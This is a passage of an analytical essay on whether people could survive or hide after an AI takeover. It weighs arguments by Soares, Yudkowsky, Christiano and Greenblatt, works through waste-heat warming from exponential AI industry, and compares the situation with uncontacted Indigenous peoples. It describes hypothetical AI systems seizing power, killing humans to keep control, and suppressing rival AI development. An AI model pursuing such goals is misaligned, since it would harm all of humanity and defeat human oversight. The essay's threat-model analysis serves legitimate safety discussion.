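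Settlers on Mars would also have nowhere to hide. Their settlement would be one of the few warm objects on a cold planet, and anyone who left it would have to carry oxygen. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's robots start to spread through the solar system within months of the attack on Earth. According to Gizmodo, Musk had not considered that AI could follow people to Mars until Hassabis raised it, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

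## Would an AI in control leave scattered people alone?

In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 sends drones after the last survivors, but some forecasters in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament thought an AI would gain little by going after people in remote places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on AISafety.info, accepts that such people would pose no threat unless they started rebuilding civilization, but argues that they would probably die anyway from the side effects of whatever the AI was building.

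### An AI that does not care either way

Nate Soares helped prove the theorem about an agent indifferent to what happens in a region, and in *But why would the AI kill us?* he applies the same reasoning to people. He assumes an AI that neither likes nor dislikes them, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

A common reply is that the rest of the solar system holds far more energy and matter than the Earth does. Soares answers that the AI can take both the asteroids and the forests, provided the forests yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) so that the Earth froze.

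Forests may matter less as fuel than Soares suggests. He recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as the ground receives from sunlight in a day. Even fairly inefficient solar panels would collect that much in a couple of months. Burning a forest would give the AI a brief head start, but the land and sunlight would be far more useful to it, and people need those too.

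Soares also does not expect trade to protect people whose labour an AI no longer needs. Horses became much rarer after cars replaced them, and those that remain are kept mostly because some people like them.

Soares's second reason why an AI might kill people is that humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another. The AI could instead watch everyone and stop each attempt, but he thinks killing them would be easier.

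If he is right, the danger people are in depends on what they can do as well as on where they live, and those in hiding would be safest while they stayed powerless. Building a rival AI takes computer chips, a lot of electricity and people who know how to use them. A band of thirty foragers has none of these. People in a bunker with a generator and several hundred graphics processors would be in more danger, even if they meant no harm, because the AI could not be sure of that.

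To be left alone, scattered people would have to stay powerless for as long as the AI remained in control. Karen families gave up most of their schooling to hide from the Burmese army, but they could hope to get it back after the war. Families hiding from an AI might never be able to open a school that taught electronics. They also could not copy the maroons, who won treaties by becoming too dangerous to ignore.

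One commenter on Soares's post disputes that killing people would be easier. The commenter argues that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, because running the guards would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. People guarded this way would survive, but not by evading the AI.

### Waste heat

Being powerless would not protect people from the heat of the AI's industry. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's present energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from sunlight, about 122,000 terawatts, so human waste heat hardly affects the global climate today and matters far less than carbon dioxide.

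Suppose, though, that an AI ran its factories on nuclear fission or fusion and doubled its power use every year, starting from humanity's present 20 terawatts. Annual doubling is plausible for an economy in which robots build more robots, and Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives roughly that rate as its main estimate, even under conservative assumptions. The AI's power use would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs (61 times present energy use) in about six years, and all of it (6,100 times) in about thirteen. At 2 per cent a year, the average growth rate since the start of the industrial age, reaching the higher level would take about 440 years.

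Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, show how to turn these figures into temperatures. A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is the temperature in degrees Celsius plus 273. It warms until it gives off as much heat as it takes in. Let *T*₀ be its temperature without waste heat, and let *x* be the waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. Heat coming in has risen by a factor of 1 + *x*, so heat going out must rise by the same factor:

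(*T* / *T*₀)⁴ = 1 + *x*, and therefore *T* = *T*₀(1 + *x*)^(1/4).

The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. The table gives the warming that each level of power use would eventually cause.

| Years of doubling | Power use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6 °C |
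| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 39 °C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 134% | 68 °C |

For most of the first decade, people might notice little. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet might start losing its water to space. If power use doubled every year, it would rise from the level that causes 6 °C of warming to the level that causes 42 °C in about three years.

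The estimate assumes that none of the power comes from sunlight, that the AI uses all of it on the Earth, and that the heat spreads evenly. It also holds the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect constant. The oceans warm slowly, so actual temperatures would lag behind those in the table. But Balbi and Lingam expect the formula to underestimate the eventual warming because it leaves out other changes to the climate. For the waste heat that industrial regions might produce in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

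The most doubtful assumption is that an AI would keep all this industry on Earth. It could build in space instead, where companies already plan to put data centres. Solar power would also heat the planet less, because most of the sunlight hitting a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C, though it would leave no land to live on.

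No terrain gives shelter from this kind of heat. A village at 3,000 metres is about 20 °C cooler than the coast, but with power use doubling every year, that would give its people less than two extra years. A deep cave would stay cool for longer, but nobody could grow food outside it.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, replied to Soares in the comments. He agrees that rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate and kill billions of people, and thinks this is more plausible than a Dyson sphere that blots out the Sun. But he guesses that letting this happen would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain.

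Keeping the Earth livable would mainly delay the AI's expansion, and Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year. An AI that expects to collect energy from other stars for billions of years would lose very little by waiting that long. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, could therefore decide what it does.

Christiano finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have no such concern. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment and many other things that do them little good. An AI's preferences would probably also be a messy product of its training. He still thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions.

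In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

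Yudkowsky is right that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. But his comparison with Arnault makes generosity look rarer than it is. Arnault could not give $77 to everyone who might ask, because giving it to the whole world would cost more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Arnault presumably does sometimes spend $77 on things he cares about only slightly, and Christiano's argument requires only that an AI do the same with a tiny share of its resources.

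A better objection is that even a tiny share of what an AI could reach would be enormous. A billionth of it might be a whole galaxy. If the AI set aside a small share of its resources for each thing it cared about, people might get one, but if it compared the Earth with everything else it could do with a galaxy, a slight liking for people would not save them. Many people give away a fairly steady share of their income, but it is unclear whether an AI would.

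### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He expects about 50 per cent of the people alive to die, on average, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

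He considers three causes of death:

- *Industrial expansion.* Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. This gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from expansion. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent.
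- *A wish to harm people.* Training might leave an AI with strong preferences about people that it could satisfy only by killing them or changing them beyond recognition. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of killing many people and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone.
- *The takeover itself.* An AI might kill people to win or to keep its hold on power. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

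The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50 per cent.

The AI might spare people because it cares about them or because it hopes for a reward, for example from aliens it expects to meet one day who would value its having kept humanity alive. Greenblatt does not defend these possibilities in detail and describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

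In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and he later lowered it to 20 per cent. One reader of the 2025 notes could not put the chance of even slight concern for humans above 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure in place of Greenblatt's 85 per cent, industrial expansion would kill most people in roughly nine cases out of ten. The result depends heavily on the chance of slight concern, which nobody knows how to measure.

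### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt lists several cases in which an AI with a slight motive to spare people would still let them die. It might be so impatient that delaying a month to spare them would lose it far more than a billionth of what it wanted. He adds that an impatient AI would also be less likely to seize power and more willing to make a deal with people instead. The AI might also never get round to sparing people, just as human organizations are bad at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

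A race between AIs is more worrying. If several were competing for land and energy, one that slowed down to protect people could lose a large share of its resources to the others. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. The gaps between rival AIs, where *The Creative Parasite* suggests people might live, might therefore be very dangerous. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to limit their growth, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

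An AI that cared slightly about people might also save them without saving the places where they live. Greenblatt thinks an AI could preserve the Earth using less than a billionth of its resources, but boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters would take even less. The AI might also scan people's brains and run them as software, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources.

Hiding could then be fatal, because the AI would have to find people before it could shelter them, and the best-hidden family would be the most likely to be left outside. Someone in a forest camp who saw a drone approaching would have no good way to tell whether it had come to kill her or to rescue her. A signal inviting people to come out would not resolve her doubt, because an AI that wanted to kill her could send the same signal.

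Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern would work out even this well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any one of an AI's preferences would interact with all its others. An AI that liked people might want to alter them, just as people who love nature might rid it of agonizing parasites if they could. If it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

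The two sides mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to have the right kind of concern, rather than about what counts as survival. Soares does not count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an improved version of them, and Greenblatt also treats people as dead if an AI has drastically changed them without their consent.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case that people would not have a good future than that they would not survive at all. An AI would need to understand people very well to make them happy for thousands of years, but it would need to know much less to leave a valley alone. Christiano's case against near-certain extinction is therefore persuasive, but it gives no particular reason to expect survival. The four are arguing about what the AI would want, and none of them thinks that people could make themselves safe by hiding.

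### Peoples who refuse contact

Some people already live beside a civilization that could easily destroy them. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that avoid contact with outsiders. Its *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) places 124 of them in Brazil and most of the others elsewhere in the Amazon. They know outsiders exist and choose to stay away. Some leave crossed spears on their hunting paths as a warning.

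The Sentinelese live alone on North Sentinel, an Indian Ocean island about the size of Manhattan. Outsiders have been trying to make contact for at least 140 years. In 1974 an official party and a film crew left a doll and a live pig on the beach, and the islanders speared both. When an Indian helicopter flew over to look for damage after the 2004 tsunami, a man aimed his bow at it. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. Seen from a distance, they appear healthy.

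The Sentinelese remain independent mainly because India chooses to leave them alone. India could land soldiers on North Sentinel Island in an afternoon, but its government stopped sending contact missions in the late 1990s, and a 1956 regulation allows it to keep other visitors away. The islanders are not hidden, since their island is mapped and photographers have taken pictures of them. Their arrows could not stop a navy, though they discourage fishermen and missionaries and make it clear that the islanders don't want visitors.

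Outsiders' restraint has kept uncontacted peoples alive partly because contact is so dangerous. Survival International reports that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. The Matis of Brazil nearly died out after outsiders contacted them in the 1970s. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) quotes one woman as saying that "all we got in return were a few machetes"; she lost her whole family except for two baby brothers.

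Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, FUNAI, used to send expeditions to contact isolated groups. It adopted a policy of leaving them alone in 1987, after many contacts had ended in epidemics. Its staff now monitor the forest from the air and look for footprints, gardens and abandoned shelters. In 1998 Brazil fully recognized the Massaco territory for an isolated people whom no outsider had yet seen.

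The isolated groups in the Amazon are a better example of evasion than the Sentinelese. They move about, keep to dense forest and flee strangers. Many are probably descended from people who escaped rubber tappers, ranchers or gunmen. After settlers' gunmen killed at least sixty Juma in 1964, a few survivors fled deeper into the forest. Missionaries found them three years later and brought disease. The known group is now three sisters, one of whom thinks an uncontacted group elsewhere may also be Juma.

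Distance protects these groups less than it once did. Survival International finds that mining, logging, farming and other commercial activities threaten 96 per cent of the 196 groups. Logging alone threatens nearly 65 per cent, and drug traffickers more than 30 per cent. It warns that almost half the groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops these activities. Survival International campaigns for stronger protection, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the record of earlier contacts makes the warning credible.

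International standards require outsiders to obtain a people's free and informed consent before using its land. Survival International argues that a people who refuse all contact cannot give consent, so nobody may lawfully do anything there. But governments vary in how far they have written the consent requirement into national law, and many enforce it poorly. In Brazil, 36 of the isolated groups live on land with no protected status.

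Being hard to detect can count against uncontacted peoples. Alan García, then president of Peru, suggested in 2007 that environmentalists had invented them to block oil drilling. According to Survival International, Brazilian officials under President Jair Bolsonaro suppressed evidence of an isolated group so that ranchers could use its territory. A government that wants land can treat a lack of evidence of inhabitants as proof that it is empty. Officials need to know roughly where these groups live to protect them, so the groups are safest when officials can map their territory without ever meeting them. This requires a good deal of trust in the officials.

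Brazil's example partly supports Christiano. There, 88 isolated groups and their Indigenous neighbours live on 75 million hectares that the state has recognized to some extent as Indigenous land. That is nearly 9 per cent of the country, far more than a billionth. But Brazil recognized that land after long campaigns by Indigenous organizations and their allies, who could vote, sue and talk to journalists. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody left with the power to campaign for people in hiding.

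Most of the harm in the Amazon comes from miners, loggers and traffickers whom the state does not control or chooses not to stop. A single AI in firm control would be able to stop such groups, so even a weak preference for leaving scattered people alone might protect them better than Brazilian law does now. Several AIs competing for resources would act more like the miners.

A government's restraint can also end when it wants the land. The Shompen live in the rainforest of Great Nicobar, an island under the same Indian administration as North Sentinel, and most of them refuse contact. India plans to build a huge industrial port there, and genocide scholars have warned that the project could wipe out the Shompen.
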